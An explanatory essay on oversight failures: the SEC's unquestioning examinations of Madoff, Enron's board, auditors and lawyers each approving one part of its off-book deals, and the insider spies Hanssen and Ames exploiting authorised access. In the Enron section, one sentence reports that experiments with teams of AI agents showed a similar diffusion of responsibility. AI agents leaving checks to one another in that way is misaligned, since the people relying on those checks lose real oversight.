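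In May 2006, SEC staff questioned Madoff under oath. He attributed his returns to "gut feel" for the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. He also testified that the trades for all his advisory accounts cleared through his account at DTC, and he gave the staff the account number. Nobody called DTC, though Madoff recalled in an interview after his conviction that he had expected the staff to call on Monday morning, when "this will be over" (quoted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*).

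The enforcement staff asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. The NASD said he did not, and the staff did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European firms he claimed to trade with, but decided not to send it. The case ended with Madoff registering as an adviser, which allowed the SEC to examine him as one, but it had not done so by the time he confessed.

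All these reviews addressed questions that made sense only if the trades were real. Front-running requires a broker to trade, and shares can be kept separate only if they exist.

### The missing query

The experts behind the Inspector General's review later did the comparison that the examiners could have done, using 14 large American stocks on a single day, January 26, 2005. According to confirmations that Madoff's firm had issued to one client fund, Fairfield Sentry, the firm held 35,682,300 shares of those stocks for the fund. DTC's records showed only 90,200 shares in the firm's account, and most of those probably belonged to its legitimate business.

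Trading volumes did not match either. On March 14, 2005, two funds run by another client, Kingate, supposedly traded 1,643,600 shares of the software company Oracle through Madoff. His firm reported only about 136,850 shares to the NASD's system for all its Oracle trades that day. The experts checked 14 stocks over four days, and Kingate's claimed volume was two to twelve times the reported total in every case.

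The DTC figures are the better evidence. The NASD's data came from reports that Madoff's own firm submitted, so a more careful fraudster might have falsified those too. Falsifying the holdings at DTC would have been much harder, because a firm's balance there goes up only when someone else delivers the shares.

Even so, a single query might not have settled the matter. On some days Fairfield's entire portfolio was supposedly in Treasury bills, which Madoff could have claimed to hold at any of several institutions, some outside the SEC's reach. He also told the New York team that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened, and American clearing data would not include those trades. The experts found this implausible because so few American shares were traded in Europe at those hours, but they accepted that examiners would have had to make further inquiries abroad. They concluded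 that the comparison would have raised a significant red flag, and that following it up would probably have exposed the fraud.

By May 2006 Madoff had said under oath that all his advisory trades cleared through one DTC account, so the European story could no longer explain a discrepancy. If the staff had asked for the account's balance on a day when his statements showed shares, the answer would have directly contradicted his testimony.

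### Why five reviews added no evidence

Suppose an official who has read the complaints thinks there is a 10% chance that Madoff's trades are fictitious. A clean review should lower that estimate only if a clean result is more likely when the trades are real than when they are fictitious. If the reviewer looks only at documents from Madoff's office, and forged documents pass as easily as genuine ones, a clean result is equally likely either way. After five such reviews, the official should still put the chance of fraud at 10%.

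If five reviews each had an independent 50% chance of catching fictitious trades, each clean review would halve the odds of fraud, and five would lower its probability from about 10% to about 0.35%. But reviewers who repeat the same test on the same documents are not independent. If the first has a 50% chance of spotting the forgery and the other four can notice only what the first would have noticed, the probability of fraud falls to about 5% after the first clean review and stays there.

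Now suppose that a query to DTC has a 95% chance of exposing fictitious trades and a 5% chance of wrongly casting doubt on real ones, perhaps because another custodian holds the shares. If DTC's records matched, the chance of fraud would fall from 10% to about 0.6%. If they didn't, it would rise to 68%. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show how one outside answer can be more informative than any number of further checks of the same files.

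Ruling out front-running should have increased suspicion that the trades were fictitious. For example, an examiner who initially put the probability of front-running at 50%, honest skill at 40% and fictitious trades at 10% would, after ruling out front-running, have to raise honest skill to 80% and fictitious trades to 20%. Senior SEC managers later said that, having found no front-running, they would have gone on to check Madoff's returns and who held the assets. The New York team instead closed its examination, although its supervisor later admitted that "we never found [out] why he was making those returns".

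Kotz found that hesitant investors were reassured because the SEC had examined Madoff and found no fraud, and that Madoff himself cited the examinations to win them over. Their reasoning was sensible given what they knew. Client funds and their auditors had no right to see the clearing data, so they relied on the SEC to check it and couldn't know that it hadn't. An investor who assumed that each of five reviews had a 50% chance of catching a fraud would have cut their estimate of the odds of fraud by a factor of 32, even though the reviews provided no evidence. In this respect, the examinations did more harm than having none.

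### Did the examiners lack time and expertise?

The SEC could cite real constraints. It received hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, and its head of examinations wrote in 2009 that a relatively small staff had to choose among a large number of firms. The attorney assigned to the 2006 case agreed in an SEC interview to not having done many investigations before. Two days before Madoff's testimony, an NASD official answered "extremely basic questions" about options from the enforcement staff. The official advised them to study more before taking the testimony, but they took it as scheduled.

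The shortage of time explains some of the delays, and perhaps the unsent letter to the NASD. The NASD's trading data were difficult to work with, and the Inspector General's experts suggested that its successor build a cleaner database for examiners. But the shortage of time does not explain why the SEC did not ask DTC for one firm's holdings of a few stocks on one day, and the agency found time to run two nearly identical examinations. Senator Richard Shelby, at the hearing where Kotz testified, said the SEC did not know how to use the resources it already had (Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify the Bernard* (2010)).

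Lack of expertise excuses the individual examiners more than it excuses the agency. The teams did not understand how Madoff's trades settled, and some of the options questions were too difficult for them. But the SEC had other staff who specialised in investment advisers, and nobody asked them to help, although managers acknowledged that they would have known to verify who held the assets. It also took very little expertise to see that an account with no transactions contradicted Madoff's claim to be trading billions of dollars' worth of shares.

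Belief probably mattered more. Kotz told the Senate that many people at the agency "just didn't believe" Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme (The Washington Times, 2009). Madoff explained that he had "too much credibility with them" (quoted in Bangor Daily News, 2009). Kotz found no evidence that anyone had bribed or otherwise improperly influenced the staff who did the reviews. Kotz was judging with hindsight, which is a fair defence for an official who never opened a file on Madoff, but a weaker one for staff who had already opened one and received answers that contradicted Madoff.

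The fictitious trades went unreviewed in that no examiner traced them to another party. Examiners approved Madoff's explanations by accepting them at face value. The complaints and the replies from Barclays and the NASD were mostly flagged and then dismissed, because the people who received them decided that they needed no action or pursued a different question. Another examination of the same kind would probably have produced another approval. The Inspector General's review instead recommended a fixed rule requiring staff to verify a sample of trades or balances with an outside party whenever an examination involves specific allegations of fraud. The SEC's examination office agreed to this and to the review's 36 other recommendations.

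### The withdrawals

The financial crisis of 2008 exposed the fraud that the reviews had missed. Clients who needed cash asked Madoff for about $7 billion, which he did not have. He confessed to his sons, who reported him, and the FBI arrested him on December 11. He pleaded guilty the following March and received a 150-year sentence.

Madoff could fake account statements, but he needed real money to pay withdrawals, so each withdrawal was a small test of his claims. He passed these tests for years because new deposits and the cash he already held covered the payments, and each payment gave the client another reason to trust him. Withdrawals seriously tested his claims only when clients asked for more money in total than he could find.

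By February 2026 Picard had returned nearly $15.38 billion to customers, according to SIPC (2026), the industry-funded body that protects brokerage customers. As of 2018, most of the money recovered had come from lawsuits against customers who had taken out more than they put in, and whose profits had been other people's deposits.

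## Approvals that each covered one part of the whole: Enron

Enron, a Houston energy company, mostly used real contracts and board resolutions and the advice of a leading accounting firm, whereas Madoff had to forge documents to get past his examiners. It was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Its directors, auditors, lawyers and managers had each approved part of the deals that brought it down, and each was reassured by the others' approval.

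*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of Enron's own board, examined the company's dealings with partnerships run by its employees. The committee could not compel anyone to talk, and several central figures refused. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which could issue subpoenas, collected over a million pages and interviewed 13 past and present directors for *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

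### The 3% rule and Chewco

A special-purpose entity (SPE) is a company or partnership with one narrow task, such as owning a power plant. It can borrow in its own name. If the company behind the SPE has to "consolidate" it, meaning include it in the company's own accounts, the SPE's debts appear as the company's.

Under the accounting practice of the late 1990s, a company could leave a special-purpose entity (SPE) out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the SPE and had put in equity worth at least 3% of the SPE's assets. Equity is the money that absorbs losses first, and it had to stay at risk for as long as the deal lasted. An outsider with $3 million could therefore keep a $100 million entity off the company's books, even if the company guaranteed loans for the other $97 million. The company could also record profits on its trades with the SPE as though the SPE were an unrelated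 company.

Enron used special-purpose entities (SPEs) heavily because its new businesses needed cash years before they earned any. Adding more debt to its own balance sheet would have threatened the credit rating that its energy trading depended on.

One of Enron's off-the-books ventures was JEDI, an investment partnership with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. In 1997 Enron arranged to buy out CalPERS for $383 million, and it needed a new independent partner to keep JEDI off its books. When it couldn't find one, it helped create Chewco, a special-purpose entity (SPE) managed by Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow.

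Chewco's money came from a $240 million bank loan that Enron guaranteed, a $132 million advance from JEDI itself, and $11.5 million of supposed equity, almost exactly 3% of the total. Kopper put in about $125,000 of the equity, some of which he transferred to a friend. Barclays Bank lent the rest under documents that used the word "yield" for interest, so that the bank could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues note that such arrangements were not unusual at the time. But Barclays demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied. Barclays therefore did not have that much of its money at risk, so at most $4.9 million, or about 1.3% of the total, could count as equity.

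Chewco therefore failed the test, and JEDI failed with it, because JEDI could stay off the books only if its partner was independent. A missing $6.6 million meant that Enron should have shown another $711 million of debt in 1997. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco, JEDI and a similar failure at a partnership called LJM1:

| Year | Net income first reported | Cut for Chewco and JEDI | Cut for LJM1 | Debt added |
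|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | – | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | – | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million | $95 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million | $8 million | $628 million |

The cuts come to $508 million, or 19% of the net income that Enron had reported over the four years.

Several people could have noticed the problem in 1997. Vinson & Elkins, Enron's outside law firm, drafted the letter that provided for the cash deposit, and an Enron officer signed it. The head of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, told Congress that his firm knew a large financial institution had supplied the equity but did not know that the institution held cash as security. Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove this. A committee of directors approved Enron's loan guarantee on a conference call in which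 Fastow described Chewco as unaffiliated with Enron. Kopper was on the call, but the minutes do not mention his role in Chewco.

### A finance chief on both sides of the deal

In June 1999 Fastow proposed to run a partnership, LJM1, that would do business with Enron while he remained its chief financial officer. A much larger one, LJM2, followed in October. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from holding a stake in any business that dealt with the company unless the chairman and chief executive found that the stake would do no harm. Kenneth Lay, who held both posts, made that finding, and the board ratified it. The directors approved LJM1 in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East.

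The directors expected LJM2 to be one more bidder for assets that Enron wanted to sell. Enron would accept its offer if the price was the best available, and could otherwise sell to someone else. In late 1999 Enron sold stakes in seven assets to the partnerships shortly before it closed its quarterly accounts, and bought five of them back afterwards. The partnerships made a profit on every one, even where the asset seemed to have lost value.

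The board adopted some controls to manage Fastow's conflict of interest and relied on others that management said it had put in place. The list of controls grew until February 2001. The table draws on both investigations, including the Powers committee's chapter on oversight, which Baird and Picker (2002) reprinted in *Enron*.

| Control | Who was to carry it out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every LJM deal | Richard Causey, chief accounting officer, and Richard Buy, chief risk officer | Both considered narrow points of procedure or risk, and neither judged whether the deals were fair to Enron overall |
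| Approve every LJM deal as well | Jeffrey Skilling, president | He testified that he was not required to, and he did not do so routinely |
| Review the year's deals | Audit committee | It spent 15 to 30 minutes a year on a bare list and never asked for a deal's approval papers |
| Review the deals every quarter | Finance committee | It did so once, using the same list |
| Review Fastow's pay from LJM | Compensation committee | Its chairman asked twice for senior officers' outside income, without naming Fastow, then dropped the matter |
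| Review Fastow's financial interest | Skilling | He looked at a handwritten projection of about $5 million over five years |
| Complete approval sheets before each deal | Enron staff and senior officers | Some deals had no sheet, some sheets lacked signatures, and some deals closed before the paperwork was complete |
| Have people outside Fastow's control negotiate for Enron | Management | In at least 13 cases the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow |

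In October 2001 the Wall Street Journal reported that Fastow had made more than $7 million from the LJM partnerships. Two directors called him to ask how much he had received, and he said $45 million. One of them wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. The board put Fastow on leave the next day. A year earlier, it had ordered a review of his LJM pay, which a similar call would have accomplished.

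In the chapter reprinted by Baird and Picker, Powers and Troubh concluded that the board should have refused a conflict that "could be managed only through so many controls and procedures". Herbert Winokur, the third member of their committee, took no part in this judgment because he had chaired the finance committee that recommended LJM2.

More controls make an arrangement safer when they back each other up, as truly independent reviews of Madoff's trades would have. But many of Enron's controls guarded against different dangers, such as an unfair price, excessive pay for Fastow, or pressure on his subordinates. If eight controls all have to hold, and each independently works 90% of the time, there is only a 43% chance that they all work. The number of such controls is therefore a rough count of the ways the arrangement can go wrong. Enron's controls also shared a weakness, because the people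 who ran them depended heavily on what Fastow and other managers told them.

Airlines and hospitals also need long lists of controls, and nobody thinks they should close, but Enron would have given up much less by refusing LJM2. Management argued that LJM2 would give Enron an additional buyer and somewhat faster, cheaper sales. Without it, Enron could still have sold to anyone else, and there would have been no conflict of interest to control. Robert Campbell, a former chairman of the oil company Sunoco, told the Senate's investigators that he would have voted against such a proposal and resigned if the board had adopted it. Most of the Enron directors the investigators interviewed still defended the decision and said they would support a similar arrangement elsewhere if it had proper controls.

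In May 1999, a month before the board voted on the scheme, an Andersen accounting specialist objected in an email, asking why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it.

### A hedge backed by the company's own shares

A hedge is a contract that pays out when an investment loses value. Enron owned stakes in other companies, revalued them every quarter, and counted the gains and losses in its earnings. By 1999 some of these stakes had risen enormously, and Skilling wanted to hedge them to protect the gains. Many were so large and hard to sell that no outside firm would hedge them at a reasonable price, so Enron created SPEs to provide the hedges and funded these SPEs largely with its own shares.

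Suppose a company has an investment worth $100 million. It gives an SPE two million of its own shares, which trade at $50, and the SPE promises to make good any fall in the investment. The investment then loses $60 million. What happens next depends on the company's share price:

| Share price | Value of the SPE's shares | Paid to the company | Loss the company reports | Shares needed to pay in full |
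|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100 million | $60 million | None | 1.2 million |
| $30 | $60 million | $60 million | None | 2 million |
| $20 | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million | 3 million |
| $10 | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | 6 million |

In every row the company's owners have really lost $60 million, because the SPE can pay only with shares that the company gave it. An outside insurer would have paid with its own money, whatever the share price. The SPE runs short when the company's share price is low, and bad investments are one cause of a low price. The company can rescue the SPE by giving it more shares, but it has to give more as the price falls, and each new share reduces the value of existing shares.

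Enron first tried this with LJM1, to protect its stake in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider. Enron had bought the stake for $10 million, and by May 1999 it was worth about $300 million. LJM1 was supposed to supply the 3% of outside equity. But the SPE started with $84 million in cash and restricted Enron shares against an obligation valued at $104 million, so it had no equity. Andersen later admitted it had been wrong to approve the SPE.

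Vincent Kaminski, Enron's head of research, says he strongly advised his boss, Buy, against the deal. He objected to Fastow's conflict of interest, to terms that favoured LJM1, and to the SPE's reliance on Enron shares. Buy did not recall the conversation. Early in 2000 Kaminski's team estimated a 68% chance that the SPE would fail to meet its obligations. Enron then cancelled the hedge, and Powers and colleagues estimate that it gave up over $70 million more than it received. Fastow's family foundation had put $25,000 into a partnership with an interest in the cancellation, and the foundation received $4.5 million about two months later.

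The Raptors, four SPEs that Enron created in 2000, repeated the idea on a larger scale. LJM2 put $30 million into the first, and Enron contributed shares and share contracts with a market value of about $537 million. The designers agreed that the SPE would not hedge anything until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. LJM2, the outside investor, therefore recovered its money and made $11 million before the SPE took on any of Enron's risk, yet its original $30 million still counted on paper as equity at risk. To fund the payment, Enron paid the SPE $41 million for protection against a fall in Enron's own share price, although the SPE's main assets were Enron shares.

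The Raptors supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. Then Enron's shares and its investments lost value at the same time, and by March 2001 two of the Raptors could not cover what they owed. Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million. Managers avoided it by transferring over $800 million in contracts for Enron stock to the Raptors just before the quarter ended, apparently without telling the board.

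Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001. Powers and colleagues calculated that the hedges had inflated its earnings by almost $1 billion in just over a year. Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion from July 2000 to September 2001, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million.

### Who relied on whom

Andersen and Enron's directors each treated the other's approval as a reason to give their own. David Duncan, who led Andersen's work for Enron, answered his colleague's email about the LJM proposal by saying that he "couldn't agree more". He did not reject the proposal, but said Andersen would accept it only if Enron's chief executive, general counsel and board approved. The directors counted Andersen as a safeguard, and the finance committee's minutes for October 1999 list the firm's review among the reasons for going ahead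 with LJM2.

The lawyers' role was similar. Winokur testified that the finance committee had relied on Vinson & Elkins to point out any problem in the memorandum offering LJM2 to investors. According to Powers and colleagues, the lawyers who reviewed the drafts concentrated on making sure the offer did not seem to come from Enron. The memorandum named Kopper and another of Fastow's subordinates as managers of LJM2, although neither had permission to take part. The directors could have learned of their involvement by reading the memorandum. One director, Robert Belfer, received a copy in the post as a potential investor and threw it away.

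In May 2000, managers presented the first Raptor to the finance committee with a list of risks that began with "accounting scrutiny". The listed remedy was that Causey and Andersen had reviewed the transaction. But Andersen had helped design it, and Causey relied on Andersen's agreement for his accounting decisions.

Each reviewer could give a defensible answer to a narrow question. Andersen considered whether a deal met the accounting rules, and Vinson & Elkins considered whether the contracts and disclosures were legally sufficient. PricewaterhouseCoopers, a rival accounting firm, assessed whether Enron had received fair value when it exchanged shares for the Rhythms hedge. The board assumed that Causey and Buy were checking the terms of each deal. Nobody was responsible for asking whether anyone outside Enron would bear the loss if an investment failed. Experiments with teams of AI agents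 have found a similar diffusion of responsibility.

Andersen came closest to seeing the whole, but it also had the most to lose by objecting. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. Andersen privately placed Enron in its "maximum" risk category. In February 2001, 14 of its partners discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he was earning from LJM, and whether to keep Enron as a client. They decided to keep it. A week later, Andersen told Enron's audit committee that it had reviewed the disclosures about deals like those with LJM and would give the company a clean audit opinion.

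### How much the directors knew

Both investigations found that the board had failed in its duties, but they differ on how far managers had kept it in the dark.

Powers and Troubh gave considerable weight to what the directors were not told. Causey's list of deals for 1999 left out two of the ten, and his 2000 list left out the assets that Enron had bought back. In May 2000 Fastow told the finance committee that LJM2 expected to earn about 18% a year on its investments, but in October he gave LJM2's own investors a figure of 51%. Powers and Troubh found no sign that the board had heard about the third Raptor or the rescue of March 2001, and did not blame the board for failing to stop them.

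The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that much of what was wrong "was not concealed". In October 2000 directors saw a chart showing that $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets was off its books, and none of them objected. The February 2001 list of LJM deals named four Raptors, although the directors later said they had known of only three. In April 2001 Winokur himself asked for a chart showing how many shares Enron might have to issue if the share price fell, and the chart mentioned the rescue.

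The subcommittee also found that Andersen had told the audit committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting practices "push limits". The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. It consists of a handwritten note by Duncan, who did not answer the subcommittee's questions, and a letter from a colleague's lawyer confirming that Duncan had discussed these risks at the meeting. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman, did not remember the phrase. He testified that when the directors asked Andersen about the deals, its usual answer was "one of comfort".

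All 13 directors interviewed denied that they had failed in their oversight. Winokur told the Senate that they could not be criticised for failing to fix problems that others had concealed from them. Andersen's lawyers replied that the firm had intended its briefings to warn the committee that Enron's accounting was risky and might later be found to break the rules.

The directors' defence is reasonable for Fastow's profits and the March 2001 rescue, though they could have asked more questions about both. It is much weaker for the first Raptor. In notes from the meeting in May 2000, the corporate secretary wrote that the deal "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility", meaning that it would smooth Enron's reported profits. The directors did not need any hidden facts to see that the deal was not a hedge, because a hedge has to transfer risk. They could reasonably rely on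 Andersen to judge the accounting treatment, but not the deal's purpose.

### What exposed it

Enron's annual filings disclosed that a senior officer ran partnerships that traded with the company, but the notes describing those trades were almost impossible to follow. James Chanos, an investor who specialised in betting that share prices would fall, began studying the filings in October 2000. He later told Congress that Enron earned surprisingly little on its capital and that he could not work out what the partnership deals did. He began betting against the shares that November. In March 2001 the journalist Bethany McLean asked in Fortune whether Enron was overpriced, and noted that its accounts were opaque.

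Neither of them could see the Chewco deposit or the terms of the Raptors. But an investor can act on a doubt without proving fraud, as the firms that stayed away from Madoff did. Most people who read the same filings did not reach the same conclusion. In his statement at the Senate hearing, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, Lieberman (2002) listed stock analysts and rating agencies among those widely blamed for failing Enron's shareholders.

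Skilling, by then chief executive, resigned in August 2001. The next day Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, wrote to Lay that she was "incredibly nervous" that the company would collapse in accounting scandals. She explained that the Raptors' outside owners had nothing at stake and that the SPEs depended on Enron's own stock. She also warned that approval from so many accountants would not protect Enron if the public learned how the deals worked.

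The people who received her letter set it aside, so it did not expose the fraud. Vinson & Elkins, which had prepared the documents for the Raptors, looked into her concerns and told the board in October that it had found nothing worth investigating further. The directors heard that an anonymous employee had complained about LJM, but not that the complaint also covered the Raptors, and none of them asked who the employee was.

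On October 16 Enron announced a charge of $544 million after tax, mostly from closing the Raptors, and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Within days, the Wall Street Journal published articles about Fastow's partnerships, and the SEC began asking questions. Investors sold, a planned merger failed, and the rating agencies cut Enron's credit rating to below investment grade. Enron lost about $70 billion in market value, according to the opening statement in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002).

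Press reports also led the board to ask about Chewco in late October. Enron's accountants and lawyers searched the files and found the December 1997 papers for the $6.6 million deposit. By November 8 the company had announced that it would restate four years of accounts.

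## Espionage through authorised access: Hanssen, Ames and Montes

Enron's managers needed somebody to approve each deal, but a spy inside an intelligence agency seldom needs approval because reading secrets is part of the job. Robert Hanssen of the FBI, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) were genuine employees, unlike the North Korean IT workers whom companies have hired under false identities. They spied using the files, meetings and computers their employers had given them for work. Ames spied for almost nine years, Montes for 17, and Hanssen on and off for more than 20.

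### Hanssen's jobs

Hanssen had three spells as a spy. The details in this table come from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General.

| Period | Buyer | Main access | Some of what he passed | Known payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–81 | GRU, Soviet military intelligence | Counterintelligence squad in New York | The identity of a long-time FBI source inside the GRU | At least $21,000 |
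| 1985–91 | KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service | Soviet Analytical Unit at headquarters | Names of the FBI's most important Soviet sources; US strategy for nuclear war | At least $500,000 and three diamonds |
| 1999–2001 | The KGB's Russian successor | FBI case database, from a desk at the State Department | Names of people under investigation for spying; two FBI sources in Russian intelligence | $50,000, and another $50,000 that the FBI found before he could collect it |

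Soviet authorities executed at least three of the sources he had named.

Before he was assigned to counterintelligence, Hanssen was a criminal investigator in New York, where he spent hours in an unmonitored room of closed files and worked out who some of the FBI's best Soviet sources were. The office later put him in charge of its counterintelligence database. In the early 1980s he worked at headquarters in a budget unit that had to justify the Intelligence Division's spending to Congress, so he received sensitive material from the whole division. In 1987 he returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit as a supervisor, a post he found "overwhelmingly attractive" because of the access it gave him.

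Hanssen's last long posting, from 1995, was as the FBI's liaison at a State Department office. The job took no more than a few hours a day, and in six years nobody wrote a performance evaluation of him. But the FBI had given him a computer connected to its case database, where he could read thousands of classified documents unrelated to his work.

### What people noticed

Nobody read the trail that Hanssen's searches left, although Justice Department regulations required the database to have an audit function.

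FBI computer specialists caught Hanssen trying to install password-breaking software. They wrote up the incident and referred it to the bureau's Security Programs Manager. Hanssen told the manager he had needed the software to connect a colour printer, and he suffered no consequences. The excuse was somewhat plausible, since installing a printer can require an administrator's password. But Hanssen had already explained away a break-in to a colleague's computer in 1992, and a manager who knew that might have asked more questions. Neither incident was in his personnel or security file.

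The FBI left Hanssen's other security breaches out of his files too. He gave away sensitive information while debriefing a Soviet defector. His colleagues decided they could not trust him and tried informally to keep material from him. A supervisor heard about the breach, but the FBI took no formal action. Hanssen later told British intelligence about a highly sensitive investigation after FBI managers had decided not to share it. In the Inspector General's view, these breaches showed that he was unfit to handle secrets, though they did not show that he was a spy.

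Hanssen's brother-in-law reported unexplained cash to a supervisor in 1990, and that report was lost in much the same way. The two now remember their conversation very differently, but the Inspector General believed the supervisor had learned enough to justify some follow-up. The FBI had no central office to collect such reports, so nobody could connect the cash with the breaches.

Hanssen carefully hid his name from his handlers but otherwise took great risks. He used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB, and he deposited the KGB's cash in an account in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. In 1993 he approached a GRU officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB. The Russians took this for an American provocation and protested to the US government. The FBI opened an investigation but failed to identify Hanssen, who followed its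 progress on the bureau's computer system.

The Inspector General concluded that Hanssen was no "master spy" and had escaped detection because of longstanding weaknesses in the FBI's counterintelligence and internal security. The list of risks supports that conclusion. But his anonymity also helped him, because a Russian informant could not simply supply his name.

### A pattern in the losses

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and the FBI lost nearly every significant human source they had on the Soviet Union. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), the CIA's director asked a senior official to review the compromised cases, and the official found problems in each that could account for its failure. The theory that every operation had held "the seeds of its own destruction" survived for years, even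 though so many failures at once were unlikely to be a coincidence.

This review examined the damage one case at a time, and it failed for the same reason that reviewing a fraud one step at a time fails. Each source had made mistakes, as most sources probably do, so a reviewer could always find an explanation specific to that case.

Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had trained for Moscow and dismissed in 1983, had also sold secrets to the KGB, but he could plausibly account for fewer than half of the more than 20 operations lost in this period. The KGB misled the CIA about the losses. It had Soviet officials hint that careless work was to blame, and made one source who was already under arrest contact someone in the United States as if nothing had happened.

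By late 1986 the chief of Soviet counterintelligence at the CIA had counted 45 cases that were compromised or in trouble. The total showed a serious problem, but to identify a culprit, investigators had to work out who had known about the lost operations. The CIA set up a team of four in October 1986 but did not require its members to have investigative training, and the team drew up no formal list of suspects. The FBI's own task force could not establish who had seen the files on the bureau's two most important lost sources, because the bureau's document controls were too poor. In September 1987 the task force reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although it had not explained how the sources were lost.

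Both of those sources had been betrayed twice, by Ames in June 1985 and by Hanssen that October.

### How Ames's lunches matched his deposits

Ames worked in counterintelligence in the CIA's Soviet division. His superiors had approved his meetings with Soviet embassy officials, supposedly to assess them as possible recruits. In April 1985, short of money while going through a divorce, he used one of these meetings to offer the KGB information for $50,000. On June 13 he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important American sources. He had carried five to seven pounds of paper out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the CIA no longer searched employees' packages.

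His courier was Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat whom the CIA thought Ames was trying to recruit, so the two could have lunch openly in Washington while exchanging documents for $20,000 to $50,000 in cash. Ames at first filed reports that made Chuvakhin seem promising enough to keep meeting, but not so promising that a colleague would want to take over. By July 1985 he had stopped filing them. The FBI noticed the missing reports and asked the CIA for them two or three times, then let the matter drop. The FBI eventually identified more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986.

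Ames took polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and other bodily responses, which an examiner interprets as signs of deception. In 1986 Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his work involved recruiting people and that he worried about an approach in Rome, his next posting. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who read the charts in 1993 thought his reactions had never been resolved. In 1991 he reacted to a question about hiding foreign contacts, and the examiner ended the test as incomplete. Four days later a different examiner passed him. The examiner who had ended the earlier test doubted Ames was a spy, but admitted in a file note to being "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

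Ames's finances first came to the CIA's attention in November 1989, when a colleague reported that he had bought an expensive house in Virginia, though he had seemed to have little money before he went to Rome. An investigator learned that the house had cost $540,000 and found no mortgage, although Ames earned less than $70,000 a year. Ames usually kept his cash deposits under $10,000 to avoid the bank reports required by the Bank Secrecy Act, but in January 1990 the Treasury found three larger transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course. Nobody took over the inquiry while he was away, and he returned to other assignments.

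Ames explained his spending by saying that his wife came from a rich Colombian family. In Rome, this story had eased a security officer's concerns. When the CIA reinvestigated him in 1991, some colleagues said they understood that the money came from his wife's family, and the reviewer counted this in his favour. But Ames had been telling colleagues the story for years, so their statements did not independently confirm it. A CIA officer in Bogotá then reported, from very limited information, that the family was prominent and financially stable. The colleague who gave the 1989 tip knew the couple well enough to know that the family was not wealthy. Even so, the CIA put its inquiry on hold that autumn.

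A joint CIA and FBI team had meanwhile started a more systematic search. It identified 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases and picked 29 for closer attention, including Ames. The team relied a good deal on instinct in choosing them, which one participant described as "some kind of vibes about them".

The evidence that singled out Ames came from records kept in different places. The CIA had the reports he had filed on his meetings with Chuvakhin. FBI headquarters had nothing on the meetings, but the FBI's Washington field office had records of many that Ames had never reported. In August 1992 a financial institution revealed that hundreds of thousands of dollars had gone into his accounts since 1985. The team found that the dates of many deposits matched those of the meetings.

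Neither the meetings nor the deposits were damning alone. Ames had permission to meet Chuvakhin, and the money could have come from his wife's relatives or, as the CIA's Inspector General noted, from smuggling emeralds. The match between the two records was harder to explain, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an employee meets a diplomat 14 times in 300 working days and makes ten large deposits in the same period. If the two are unrelated, each deposit has about a 14% chance of falling on the day of a meeting or one of the next two working days, so one or two matches would be normal. The chance of eight or more is about one in 200,000. Even if the team ran the same comparison on 198 innocent people with similar records, the chance that any of them would match so well would be only about one in 1,000.

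The CIA could have tried this comparison long before 1992. Two of the three transactions that the Treasury reported in January 1990 were cash deposits from 1985 and 1986, the years of the lunches. Two dates would not have proved anything, but they would have been a good reason to ask a bank for records of his other deposits. The CIA did not make the comparison then, and Ames spent most of the following year in its Counterintelligence Center, where he could see data on American double agents.

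The match made Ames the leading suspect, but the FBI wanted proof of espionage. It searched his rubbish and his home computer, followed him to a mailbox where he left chalk marks for the Russians, and arrested him in February 1994. By then the Soviet Union had executed ten of the sources he had betrayed.

### The wrong man

Ames's spying could not explain every loss. In 1989 someone had warned Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying, that he was under investigation. A discovery by Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer, had exposed Bloch. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the FBI focused on Kelley because the Bloch case had been compromised. Hanssen had also known about the case and had told the KGB about it.

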